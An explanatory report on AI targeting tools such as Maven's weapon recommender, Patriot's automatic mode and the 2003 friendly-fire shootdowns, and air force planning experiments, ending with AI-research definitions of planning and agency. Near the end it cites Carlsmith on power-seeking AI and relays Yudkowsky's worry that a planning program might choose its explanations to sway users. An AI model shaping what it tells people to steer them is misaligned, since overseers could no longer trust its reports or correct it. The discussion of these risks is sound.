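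Anthropic's Claude was the first such model in Maven. In 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms restricting Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. CSIS says it is unclear which company's model will replace Claude in Maven. Any replacement could change the courses of action the software drafts, even if the asset recommender stays the same.

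### One strike or the whole force?

CSIS writes of candidate assets "for a given strike", Stanley of the best asset for "a target", and Klare of "any given target", so all three describe ranking assets for each target. None describes Maven choosing all its weapon-target pairs together, and none names the algorithm. Palantir's patents and technical manuals may contain more detail.

The criteria in the captions don't include target value, which is also weak evidence that the software ranks weapons for each target separately. A target's value multiplies every weapon's score equally, so it doesn't affect which weapon ranks first for that target. Software needs a value, or some other measure of priority, only when it has to decide which of two targets gets a weapon suited to both. The missing value isn't proof, because the sliders may be only the part of the calculation that users can adjust,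 and a force-wide program could also work without values, for example by minimizing the total time to reach all the targets.

Another caption reads "Continuous Optimization On". Flecto takes this to mean that recommendations stay up to date as the tactical picture changes. Whenever a vehicle moves, the software could recalculate one target's ranking, or it could solve the whole assignment again and change several pairs at once. A force-wide solver would fit naturally in the "pending pairing" column, where several targets may be waiting for a weapon, but the demonstration put only one target through that column.

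Even a pure ranking tool can end up allocating the force. If selecting the Stryker for one target removes it from the lists for all the others, weapons are assigned as they were by the officer in the earlier example, with each target in turn getting the best weapon still available, and the result depends on the order in which staff open the cards. If the Stryker stays on the other lists, someone has to notice when it has been selected for two targets and resolve the conflict. The public descriptions don't establish which of these happens.

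For air power, a better reason to doubt that Maven allocates across the whole force is that it would lack the data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco imagine a tool that has to send four cruise missiles against a target and finds a squadron with two suitable aircraft and two free pilots. Unless the tool has records of each pilot's qualifications, someone has to call the squadron to ask whether those pilots may use that missile. Squadrons keep these details in their own files, and in July 2026 no single database combined them. The two analysts write that their proposed solutions "do not exist", although parts may be in development and classification limits what outsiders can learn about current systems.

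*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley described a similar gap in supply, telling a conference in September 2026 that the department was "really good" at tactical uses of data but not at connecting them to supply chains and logistics. Without that connection, a force-wide allocator could work from today's stocks but could not sensibly decide how much to hold back for the third month of a war.

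Artillery is different because Maven already has information about the firing units, the targets and the commander's priorities in one place. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco credit Maven with helping an Army corps develop and prioritize targets for ground fires. The published algorithms run quickly, so a solver that paired all of a corps's guns and launchers with all of its targets would be a modest addition, and Palantir could have built one without announcing it.

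Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" among Maven's six baseline capabilities. This is the strongest hint that Maven does more than rank, but the phrase could refer to either an optimizer or a shared workspace where people plan and a program fills in forms.

On present evidence, Maven ranks assets for individual targets, and whether it also allocates them across a force remains unknown.

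### A five-year forecast that lasted two

In February 2024, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of Project Maven, predicted that the US military would need five years to feel comfortable enough to start using AI to recommend the ideal weapon or the best order of attack. Manson (2024), in *AI Targeting, Used in US Airstrikes, Is Just The Beginning*, reports that Shanahan expected confidence to come from exercises and improvements made alongside real operations. He also warned that if something went "horribly wrong" with such a system in an automated mode, people would stop using it for a long time.

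Evidence from Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, supported this caution. Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* reported that same month that computer vision had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 US air strikes in Iraq and Syria on February 2. Schuyler Moore, the command's chief technology officer, said Maven's AI helped find possible targets, but the command did not use it to verify them or to deploy weapons against them. The command had also tried an AI recommendation engine in exercises in late 2023, and it "frequently fell short" of human planners at choosing weapons and deciding the order of attacks.

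Two years later, however, Stanley presented automatic identification of the best asset as a working feature that the Pentagon was deploying across the department. Klare reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven in Iran to identify top-priority targets and to help choose the weapons. Maven was therefore recommending weapons about three years earlier than Shanahan had forecast.

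None of the 2026 accounts clearly describes Maven proposing an order of attack. Klare writes that commanders can use Maven with Claude to list targets and rank them by strategic importance, but that ranking may not be the order in which to attack them. For example, a force may need to destroy a minor radar first so that its aircraft can reach a major headquarters.

They also don't show whether the recommendations are now good. Shanahan was predicting that the military would become comfortable with the recommender, while Moore was describing how well it performed. The military could have become comfortable with it because it improved, because the war left little time for alternatives, or both. CSIS writes that "by all accounts" Maven's performance has improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024. But that judgement covers the whole system, and CSIS gives no new comparison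 between the recommender and human planners of the kind Moore described. Moore's remark, now almost three years old, is therefore still the most specific public evidence on the quality of an American weapon recommender.

War seems to have sped up Maven's adoption, which Shanahan expected to follow a gradual build-up of confidence. Moore told Bloomberg that "everything changed" after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, when Central Command went from a year of digital exercises to using Maven in operations. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and linked the increase to the Iran war.

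### How much of the Iran campaign was Maven's work?

Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran, began on February 28, 2026. The published counts are consistent with one another, but their sources differ in how much they attribute to Maven.

| Period | Targets struck | How the claim describes Maven's part | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | The US used Maven "to help strike" them | CSIS |
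| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | Not mentioned | White House count of April 8, reported by Klare |
| 38 days | 13,000 | The operation "leveraged" Maven "to conduct strike missions" | Stanley, quoted by Breaking Defense |
| 38 days | 13,000 | Maven helped the military strike them | Stanley, paraphrased by Harper |

Stanley's figure matches the White House's count of everything the US military struck. It does not measure how many targets Maven found or paired with weapons. "Helped" could cover both a target whose weapon the recommender chose and one that planners only looked up on Maven's map. When Breaking Defense asked what the system had produced in the war, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples.

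CSIS goes further than the officials, calling the first day's total "a tenfold increase over what was possible" before Maven, but it doesn't explain where the earlier figure comes from. It also cites an unnamed official who told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times as fast and that language models add another factor of five. Faster targeting doesn't increase strikes proportionally, because a force can't hit more targets than its aircraft and missiles can reach.

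The first day is also a poor test of Maven's effect, because staffs can prepare targets for an opening attack well before a war. That day's total depends heavily on how many weapons were in place and how long the planning lasted. If the force struck about 1,000 of the 13,000 targets that day, it averaged about 320 a day over the other 37 days. That average probably reflects more of the work Maven could speed up, such as finding new targets and reassigning weapons, but no one has published a comparable rate for the same force without the software.

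*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that the first day's tempo was "unachievable by humans alone". It also argues that misunderstandings about AI's role have obscured the deeper question of how quickly militaries are giving up deliberation for speed.

Usage figures don't show how much people used Maven's weapon recommender either. The Pentagon told Breaking Defense that, month to month, use of Maven rose by 38 percent on unclassified networks and 89 percent on classified ones during the operation. Peak daily use measured in tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process, rose by 4,425 percent and at one point reached about 20 billion a day. The token figures indicate heavy use of language models, perhaps to summarize reports, but they wouldn't capture recommendations from a conventional ranking program, which uses no tokens.

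### From approval to firing

According to *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026), Palantir told the defence publisher Janes in May 2026 that customers can run parts of the Palantir Platform, the software behind Maven, so that the system makes the whole connection from sensor to weapon once a person approves a target. In trials, a soldier on the ground used a phone or tablet to approve targeting information and pass it on.

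In another example, the platform sends a message over Link 16, a military radio data network, to an aircraft's fire control computer. The pilot then only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defence business in the UK, told Janes that a human remains in the loop, but the system can adapt to how far a military "wants to automate targeting" within the law. Janes understands that some European militaries are further along than others in connecting sensors to weapons automatically.

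These are a supplier's statements about what its platform allows, so they don't establish how US forces have set up Maven. They do suggest that each customer largely chooses how much to automate. In the Link 16 example, a pilot still has to act after the approval. With a ground launcher that fires on receiving the order, the approval could be the last human act. Automating these connections also removes the people who used to retype coordinates and relay orders, who made errors but also had a chance to notice them.

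American officials consistently say that people make the decisions. In 2024 Moore told Bloomberg that "every step that involves AI has a human checking in at the end". Stanley told an audience in 2026 that "you always have the human who will analyze the situation" and apply context and legal intent. In June 2026 the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The department said that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reports continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. Whether Agent Network uses Maven's asset recommender is unclear.

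All of these assurances can be true of a system that ranks every weapon for every target. They cover who makes the decision, but not how many options that person sees, whether the list includes other targets the same weapon could have been used against, or how often people reject the top match. The Pentagon could publish a rejection rate without revealing any single strike, but officials did not give one in these statements.

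### Program status and spread

In a memo of March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg moved to make Maven permanent by ordering that it become a program of record, an approved acquisition program with its own place in the budget. Every combatant command was using the system by then. Feinberg promised "stable funding and resourcing" in the memo, which Bloomberg saw, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). He set a deadline of September 30, the end of the fiscal year. Reports in late November mentioned the order but did not confirm that the transition was complete.

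Feinberg justified the change by citing Maven's importance to Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors and weapons across all the services. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle management platform, according to CSIS. If the command-and-control effort succeeds, it will supply much of the shared data that a force-wide allocator needs, but that is some way off. A 2025 Government Accountability Office report cited by CSIS found that the Pentagon had neither a framework to guide the effort nor concrete goals for it.

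The services are adopting Maven at different speeds. *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (U.S. Marine Corps, 2025) announced a contract that in principle gave all Marines access, from tactical units to support staff. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a larger licence took effect on October 1, 2026, and *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that every command and organization in the service can now use it. *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported on November 25 that the Coast Guard, whose work is mostly not combat, is pursuing Maven too. Because users' work varies so much, the number of accounts is a poor guide to how many people match weapons to targets.

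The autumn's news about Maven covered licences, names and staff, but no change to the recommender was reported. After President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the office that runs Maven became the Super Intelligence Office and removed most of its senior positions from its website. Pentagon spokespersons declined to confirm who directs the Maven program, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). An anonymous source told Vincent that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury, appointed director in August, no longer held the post. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, said that who runs such a program "isn't a minor detail". The director would be an obvious person to ask who sets the recommender's default weights.

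## Which other military systems allocate fire automatically?

Some weapons have been able to fire without a person's approval since the 1980s. The best-known American examples are Aegis and Patriot, which defend against aircraft and missiles. According to public descriptions, their software mainly decides whether to shoot at an approaching object now. Some tools announced in 2026 can't fire anything, but the maker of one says it plans strikes over a month or two. So how much a system does by itself is a poor guide to how much it plans. The table compares systems by how many targets they handle, how far ahead they plan, who approves the result and what public evidence exists.

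| System | One target or many? | How far ahead? | Who approves? | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis and Patriot in automatic mode | Tracks many, but the method of sharing out interceptors is unclear | Threats now in view | Nobody for each shot, though an operator can stop it | Combat use and official inquiries |
| FIRESTORM (US Army) | One at a time | Present target | A person | Army exercise |
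| GIS Arta (Ukraine) | One at a time | Present target | Unclear | Press reports |
| Fire Factory (Israel) | Thousands | A schedule of raids | People approve targets and raid plans | Press report citing an official |
| DASH 2 prototypes (US Air Force) | Accounts differ | Present problem | A person | Experiment |
| DASH 3 prototypes (US Air Force) | A whole tactical problem | A sequence of actions | A person | Experiment |
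| Omega (Smack Technologies) | Many | A month or two | A commander | Vendor's claims |
| Agent Network (US Defense Department) | Not stated | Not stated | A commander | Official announcement |

### Automatic fire in air defence

The Navy uses Aegis on ships, and the Army uses Patriot on land. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that both contained expert systems, an early form of AI, that could automatically engage incoming missiles and aircraft if operators turned that function on. The Navy commissioned its first Aegis ship in 1983, and the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984.

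CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the levels of automation in Patriot and Aegis. At the manual level, an operator labels each track (an object the radar is following) as friendly, unknown or hostile. Software can take over the labelling, using the object's position, speed and radio emissions and whether it answers an electronic "friend or foe" query. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the software also identifies and ranks threats, but an operator has to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets preset criteria unless an operator stops it. Aegis has equivalent modes, and can also remove tracks from the operator's display if they meet the criteria for false tracks, such as clutter from bad weather.

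Patriot can fire automatically because its crews have too little time to act. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too fast for a person to take part directly. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. A contractor's engineer told him that Patriot's automatic logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That guidance changed after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. According to CSET, Army guidance had made it the default by 2002.

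A system can fire automatically without solving the assignment problem well. Laird wrote in *Heterogeneous Defensive Naval Weapon Assignment to Swarming Threats in Real-Time* (2016) that the Navy still had no integrated operational system for allocating a ship's different weapons against a mixed swarm of air, surface and underwater threats, and crews assigned the weapons by hand.

Laird's thesis describes a prototype called Athena. It scores each feasible pairing of weapon and threat by the threat's priority, the time left to engage it and the chance of success, and a solver then chooses the set of pairings with the highest total score. The program does this for three time periods at once, so it can assign a weapon to a threat that isn't yet in range. In a simulated attack on a single ship, with four weapon systems and 13 threats, it compared 312 possible pairings and finished in two to three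 seconds on a laptop, so the computing was already easy ten years ago, at least at that scale. Laird envisaged running it with or without an operator in the loop.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US and its allies deployed about 60 Patriot fire units to defend against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, found that the units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But Patriot units also shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three people.

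Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down about one aircraft for every 20,000. Hawley puts the total number of Patriot engagements at 11, so nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft. The Board estimated that friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by 4,000 to one. At that ratio, software that very rarely misclassifies an aircraft as a missile can still fire a large share of its shots at friendly aircraft.

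The first aircraft was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. A Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide, followed their rules of engagement and launched. The crew made the decision to fire, but they relied on the software's classification. The software's criteria for that classification were "very broad" because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the threat known to exist in Iraq. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

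The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder also had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so it could communicate only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. It lacked a full picture of the airspace and one of the sets of codes for recognizing friendly aircraft. The British inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery lacked full links to its headquarters, not that it fired by itself.

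Commanders then wanted a second look before each shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, this safeguard failed when radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track and the tactical director at a battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F-18.

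Nobody had ordered the launcher to fire. The system chose the weapon by a very simple rule, using whichever launcher was available first. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board blamed poor friend-or-foe identification, weak links between air defence systems, and the way Patriot operated. The Army had trained operators to trust "largely automatic" software, an approach that might suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft. The Board called for more operator control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. An Army briefing went further and recommended running Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's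 *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

Turning off automatic fire would not have prevented all the Patriot incidents. CSET notes that in some of them the system was only in semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified track. Hawley more usefully faults the design of Patriot's automatic mode, which was almost all or nothing, with few "decision leverage points" where operators could influence an engagement under way. An allocation tool that shows only its finished list of weapon-target pairs has the same defect.

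Some of these weaknesses were known before the war. Friend-or-foe identification had performed badly in exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Hawley had warned Army developers about the automatic mode in 1992 and "got nowhere". *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that military software accidents are more likely when operators can give feedback only in final testing, when it is too late to change the basic design.

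### Guns and aircraft against ground targets

Less is public about tools for attacking ground targets, and much of it comes from officials and developers. In 2020, the US Army tried out FIRESTORM at Project Convergence, an exercise in Arizona. The program took in target data from other systems and recommended a weapon. Ukraine's GIS Arta, which journalists often compare to a ride-hailing app, collects target positions from drones and observers and finds artillery within range. As described, both do much the same job as Maven's recommender.

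Bloomberg reported in July 2023 that Israel's Fire Factory takes targets the military has already approved, calculates the ammunition needed, assigns thousands of targets to aircraft and drones in order of priority, and proposes a schedule. An Israeli military official told Bloomberg that people approve both the individual targets and the raid plans.

If this is accurate, Fire Factory is the clearest publicly reported case of force-wide allocation in a fielded strike system. It also adds timing to the weapon-target pairs, which brings its output closer to the US Air Force's Master Air Attack Plan. But the report doesn't establish what the program maximizes, who sets the priorities, or whether the officer who approves a raid plan can see which targets it has postponed.

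Fire Factory is less well known than two other Israeli systems, Gospel and Lavender, which help find targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list both as decision-support systems, along with Ukraine's Delta.

### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force compared software with human planners in three experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The Air Force said that in the first experiment, AI made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes.

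In DASH 2, six company teams and one from the Air Force's battle lab in Las Vegas had two weeks to build tools to "match effectors", the service's term for finding the best available weapon for an identified target. Henley reports in the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, that the tools answered in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people working without them, and had accuracy "on par with human performance".

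Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the project, was more cautious. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. But he said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as failing to account for which sensor suits the weather, and a planner needs more expertise to catch them than to catch absurd ones. Claude blamed the two-week deadline and expected later versions to make fewer errors.

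Both officials could be right if many of the human plans were also unusable, but neither account gives the human error rate for DASH 2. The closest figure is that one algorithm's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time. According to Henley, a single adjustment would have raised that to over 90 percent.

The two accounts also describe the task differently. Henley writes about choosing the best weapon for one identified target, while Claude spoke of striking a given set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons, which sounds like force-wide allocation. Public descriptions of Maven are ambiguous in the same way, but here the ambiguity affects an experiment that the Air Force designed specifically to test weapon matching.

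Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At one minute per solution, a person would need more than 100 hours to check one company's output. Another person or program would have to narrow the options before a commander saw any, and that selection could matter as much as the commander's final choice.

In the autumn of 2025, DASH 3 moved on to whole courses of action. American, Canadian and British operators used tools from seven teams to work on problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley gives the main results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

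| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| Share judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

The 97 percent is for the best tool only, and the Air Force account gives no scores for the others. Much of the gap may also come from how the Air Force set up the test. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the organizers deliberately put operators under pressure and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training but no experience of electronic warfare.

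People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included each weapon's chance of defeating a given target and so spared both sides most of the weaponeering. But the company with the best tool had cleaned up all the data and reworked the written guidance beforehand so that its program could read both. The human operators had to remember the material, and they often forgot it.

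Weather was also largely missing from the test. The simulation couldn't fully include it, so staff manually announced effects such as airfield closures. DASH 3 therefore did little to test whether the developers had fixed the kind of error that Claude described. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

The results show that, given clean data, software can draft a usable plan for an unfamiliar problem much faster than people under stress. But they don't show that it would make at most half as many mistakes as experienced staff working on familiar problems with their own systems. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. In the Air Force's framework, generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can execute.

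### From pairing to campaigns

Omega is planning software from Smack Technologies. Andy Markoff, who runs the company, describes it in Military Times' *Defense startup's AI aims to make every munition count* (2026). Markoff served in Mosul with the Marine Raiders in 2016, where he had thousands of potential targets and few weapons. He kept some aircraft waiting in case a more important target appeared, and says "that was all math I was doing in my head". Dynamic assignment methods try to solve this problem of holding weapons in reserve.

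Markoff claims that Omega works out which targets to strike over a month or two, and in what order, to wear down an enemy force. The commander uploads intelligence and planning documents and selects units and boundaries, and the software produces a high-level plan and detailed tasks. During the operation, the commander can adjust the plan as intelligence, ammunition stocks or the weather change. Markoff says people sometimes need about a month to build such a plan. In a March 2026 funding announcement, Smack Technologies claimed its products could plan "in seconds" for periods up to six months ahead.

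The claims about Omega are its vendor's, and the evidence for them consists of an interview and a 14-minute video that the company normally shows to generals. Neither explains the algorithm or compares Omega's plans with those of human staff. In September 2026, Markoff said that Smack had contracts with three branches of the US military and was moving from prototypes to production.

A long sequence of strikes is also much harder to test than the match between a weapon and a target. Experts can check within minutes whether a missile suits a target, but whether the fourth week's strikes make sense depends on how the enemy reacts to the first three weeks of strikes. Markoff says that Omega gives commanders several options with the advantages and drawbacks of each. That could reveal hidden planning if the drawbacks include the targets that each option leaves for later, but the article doesn't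 include that detail.

Agent Network, the set of AI agents that the Pentagon announced in June 2026, starts from intelligence rather than from a target list. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* names the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners. Agent Network is built on Palantir's command-and-control software and uses technology from a newer company, Lumbra, to coordinate the agents. The department promises commanders "clearly presented options" but doesn't specify whether an option includes a weapon, so it isn't clear whether Agent Network allocates fire.

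Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, who argues that such agents have a built-in limit. A language model does a fixed amount of computing for each token it produces, so Sikka concludes that it will get tasks wrong if they need more. Weapon-target assignment can be such a task for a model that works alone. But an agent can hand the calculation to a conventional solver, so the argument applies less to a well-designed system than to a chatbot.

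Defense One also reports a concern that is harder to dismiss. A Defense Department security official who isn't directly involved in Agent Network said that offices across the department are building their own agents, that tracking each one's performance is a major challenge, and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. Agents working for different commands could also each recommend using the same scarce missiles.

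## Is computing an allocation the same as planning?

People who build and use targeting software apply the word "planning" loosely. The "course of action" in Maven's demonstration sent one vehicle against one target, while Omega's maker says the software lays out a month or two of strikes. AI researchers have stricter definitions, which they wrote with robots, board games and future AI in mind, not to support a position on weapons.

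### What counts as planning

*Introduction*, the first chapter of *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and colleagues, 2025), describes planning as "choosing and organizing actions that can achieve a goal". It separates planning from acting, which includes deciding how to carry out each action as circumstances change. In *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning*, Nau (2025) describes how a program plans by predicting what each action would do, then searching over the predicted situations and the feasible ways of organizing the actions. Nau notes that neither step necessarily implies consciousness.

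*Lecture slides for Automated Planning* (Nau, 2013) distinguishes planning from scheduling. A scheduler decides when and how to perform a given set of actions within limits on time and resources, while a planner decides which actions to use. A parcel carrier's software only schedules, because the carrier has to deliver every parcel. If a staff had already decided which targets to strike and how hard, an allocator would only be scheduling too. But weapon-target assignment normally lets the solver leave a target out, so the solver also chooses the actions.

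Another textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, requires more. It defines planning as finding a sequence of actions to achieve a goal. An agent can seldom achieve a goal in one step, so what it should do now depends on what it will do later. A static assignment has no later step, so it would not count as planning under this definition. It would count under Austin Tate's definition, quoted in Nau's 2013 slides, which says a plan is usually a set of actions, with constraints on them, "for execution by some agent or agents". That definition also allows the planner to be different from whoever carries out the plan.

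Optimization is a wider category that includes planning. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. The definition concerns the algorithm inside a system, not its behaviour, so a bottle cap isn't an optimizer even though it keeps water in the bottle, because it doesn't search for anything. Every weapon-target assignment solver that searches for a high objective value is an optimizer in this sense, but so is a program that scores ten vehicles and displays the best one. Being an optimizer is therefore not enough to show that a program plans.

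In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) uses "agentic planning" to mean making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. The objectives can be short-term, the planning can stop when a task ends, and a system that only answers questions can qualify. Carlsmith includes AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but excludes thermostats. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it chooses its output to promote an objective of its own. An allocator is a borderline case because it selects a plan based on its score, much as AlphaGo selects a move, but executes nothing unless someone connects it to a weapon.

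Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. In their example, a mouse can go left or right to look for cheese, which is usually on the right. If someone changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse learns this, it goes left. A thermostat would keep switching on the heater in the cold even if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent.

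Suppose a solver must assign four identical weapons to targets A, B and C, which are worth 10, 6 and 2, and each weapon has a kill probability of 0.5 against any target. The best allocation sends two weapons to A and two to B. If the enemy reinforces B and the kill probability against it falls to 0.1, the best allocation becomes three weapons on A and one on C, but the solver will find it only if someone enters the new number in its table. The solver can't adapt to a change that the table can't express, such as B becoming useless to the enemy once A is gone.

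A policy learned in simulation, like the one Palmas trained to defend against drones, would generally fail this test after training because it no longer changes. Kenton and colleagues would count the training process as the agent instead. So on their account, an ordinary solver with an up-to-date table can be closer to an agent than a trained neural network is.

*Discovering Agents* also shaped the definition of "functional agency" in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025). Its conditions include generating actions toward a given objective and representing how actions relate to outcomes. Since the objective is given, it can come from someone else.

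### Six tests for four programs

These definitions are different combinations of a few properties that a program can have or lack. The table lists these properties as tests and adds another, whether the program sets its own goals, because people often have this in mind when they say that software "only follows orders". The full loop is software that allocates weapons, assesses the damage and draws up the next target list.

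| Test | Per-target ranker | Static solver | Dynamic solver | Full loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it score options by outcomes? | Partly: it may score only speed and fuel | Yes: expected value destroyed | Yes: expected value over all rounds | Yes in each round, though nobody need have written a score for the whole |
| Does it have a model of consequences? | Barely: arrival time, for example | Yes: kill probabilities | Yes: also how survivors and stocks change | Yes: damage reports also update the list of survivors |
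| Does it search over joint choices? | No: it treats each target alone | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it contains a force-wide solver |
| Does it look ahead in time? | No | No: it commits every weapon at once | Yes: later rounds affect the first | Only if its solver is dynamic |
| Does it execute without approval? | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not by itself | Depends on where people can stop it |
| Does it set its own goals? | No | No | No | Not unless it also gives new targets their values |

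The answers on execution are nearly the same across the table because execution depends on how someone connects the software, not on what it calculates. If an engineer connected a ranker to a launcher, the launcher would fire without anyone's approval, but the ranker would plan no better than before. Patriot's automatic mode is close to this case.

None of the definitions requires a planner to set its own goals. A staff officer who works out how to carry out a commander's intent is planning, even though the commander set the goal. So the fact that a commander supplies an allocator's aims is no evidence that the allocator doesn't plan.

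The ranker does not choose actions jointly or look ahead, and it does not plan in any of the textbook senses. The dynamic solver plans in all of them. The static solver is disputed because it chooses actions together but not in sequence. Ghallab and colleagues' broader wording seems more suitable, because deciding which targets to leave alone, the most consequential choice, is already part of the static problem. Adding time makes that choice harder to foresee.

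### The route-finder argument

In 2012 Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, which worked on the risks of advanced AI. He objected, among other things, that the institute had neglected the difference between AI that acts and AI that only advises. The institute's director acknowledged that it had not yet addressed the point clearly in writing.

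*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument that agents and tools share a first step, calculating which action would maximize some parameter given the available data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool reports it in a form the user can understand, along with its likely intermediate outcomes and other high-scoring actions. The main example is Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky thought it a category error to describe such a program as wanting anything. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to trick the user.

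By this standard, an allocator that waits for approval is a tool, which supports the officials who call it decision support. But the standard also covers what the tool displays. In the example with A, B and C, the best plan scores 12. Moving one weapon from B to A would score 11.75, and moving it to C instead would score 11.5. A tool of the kind Karnofsky described would show these alternatives, so an officer could see that giving C a weapon lowers the score by only half a point. An allocator that lists only its four recommended shots performs the first step of a tool but only part of the second.

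In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), a researcher at the institute, argued that a tool and an agent need much the same machinery, such as a model of the world and a method for finding good plans. He wrote that "the insides would look a lot more similar than the outsides." Karnofsky had sketched a program that checks every possible action, but a route-finder has too many routes for that. Yudkowsky would start with A* search, which uses an estimate of the remaining distance to avoid exploring unpromising routes. A faster version guarantees only that the route is within a known factor of the best. The programmer's choice of algorithm therefore partly determines which route the driver sees. Likewise, a greedy rule and an exact solver can allocate the same weapons to different targets.

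Explaining the answer is also difficult. The full explanation of why the chess program Deep Blue recommends a pawn move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Designers could instead reward a program for making users understand its plans. Yudkowsky warned that a capable program might then choose its explanations for their effect on the user, with results that nobody intended.

Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software naturally takes the form of advice. Computers reallocate memory without a user's approval, cars apply stability control, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Programmers leave people out of a decision whenever involving them is too burdensome or adds too little. In air defence the burden is delay, and the Army made Patriot's automatic mode the default.

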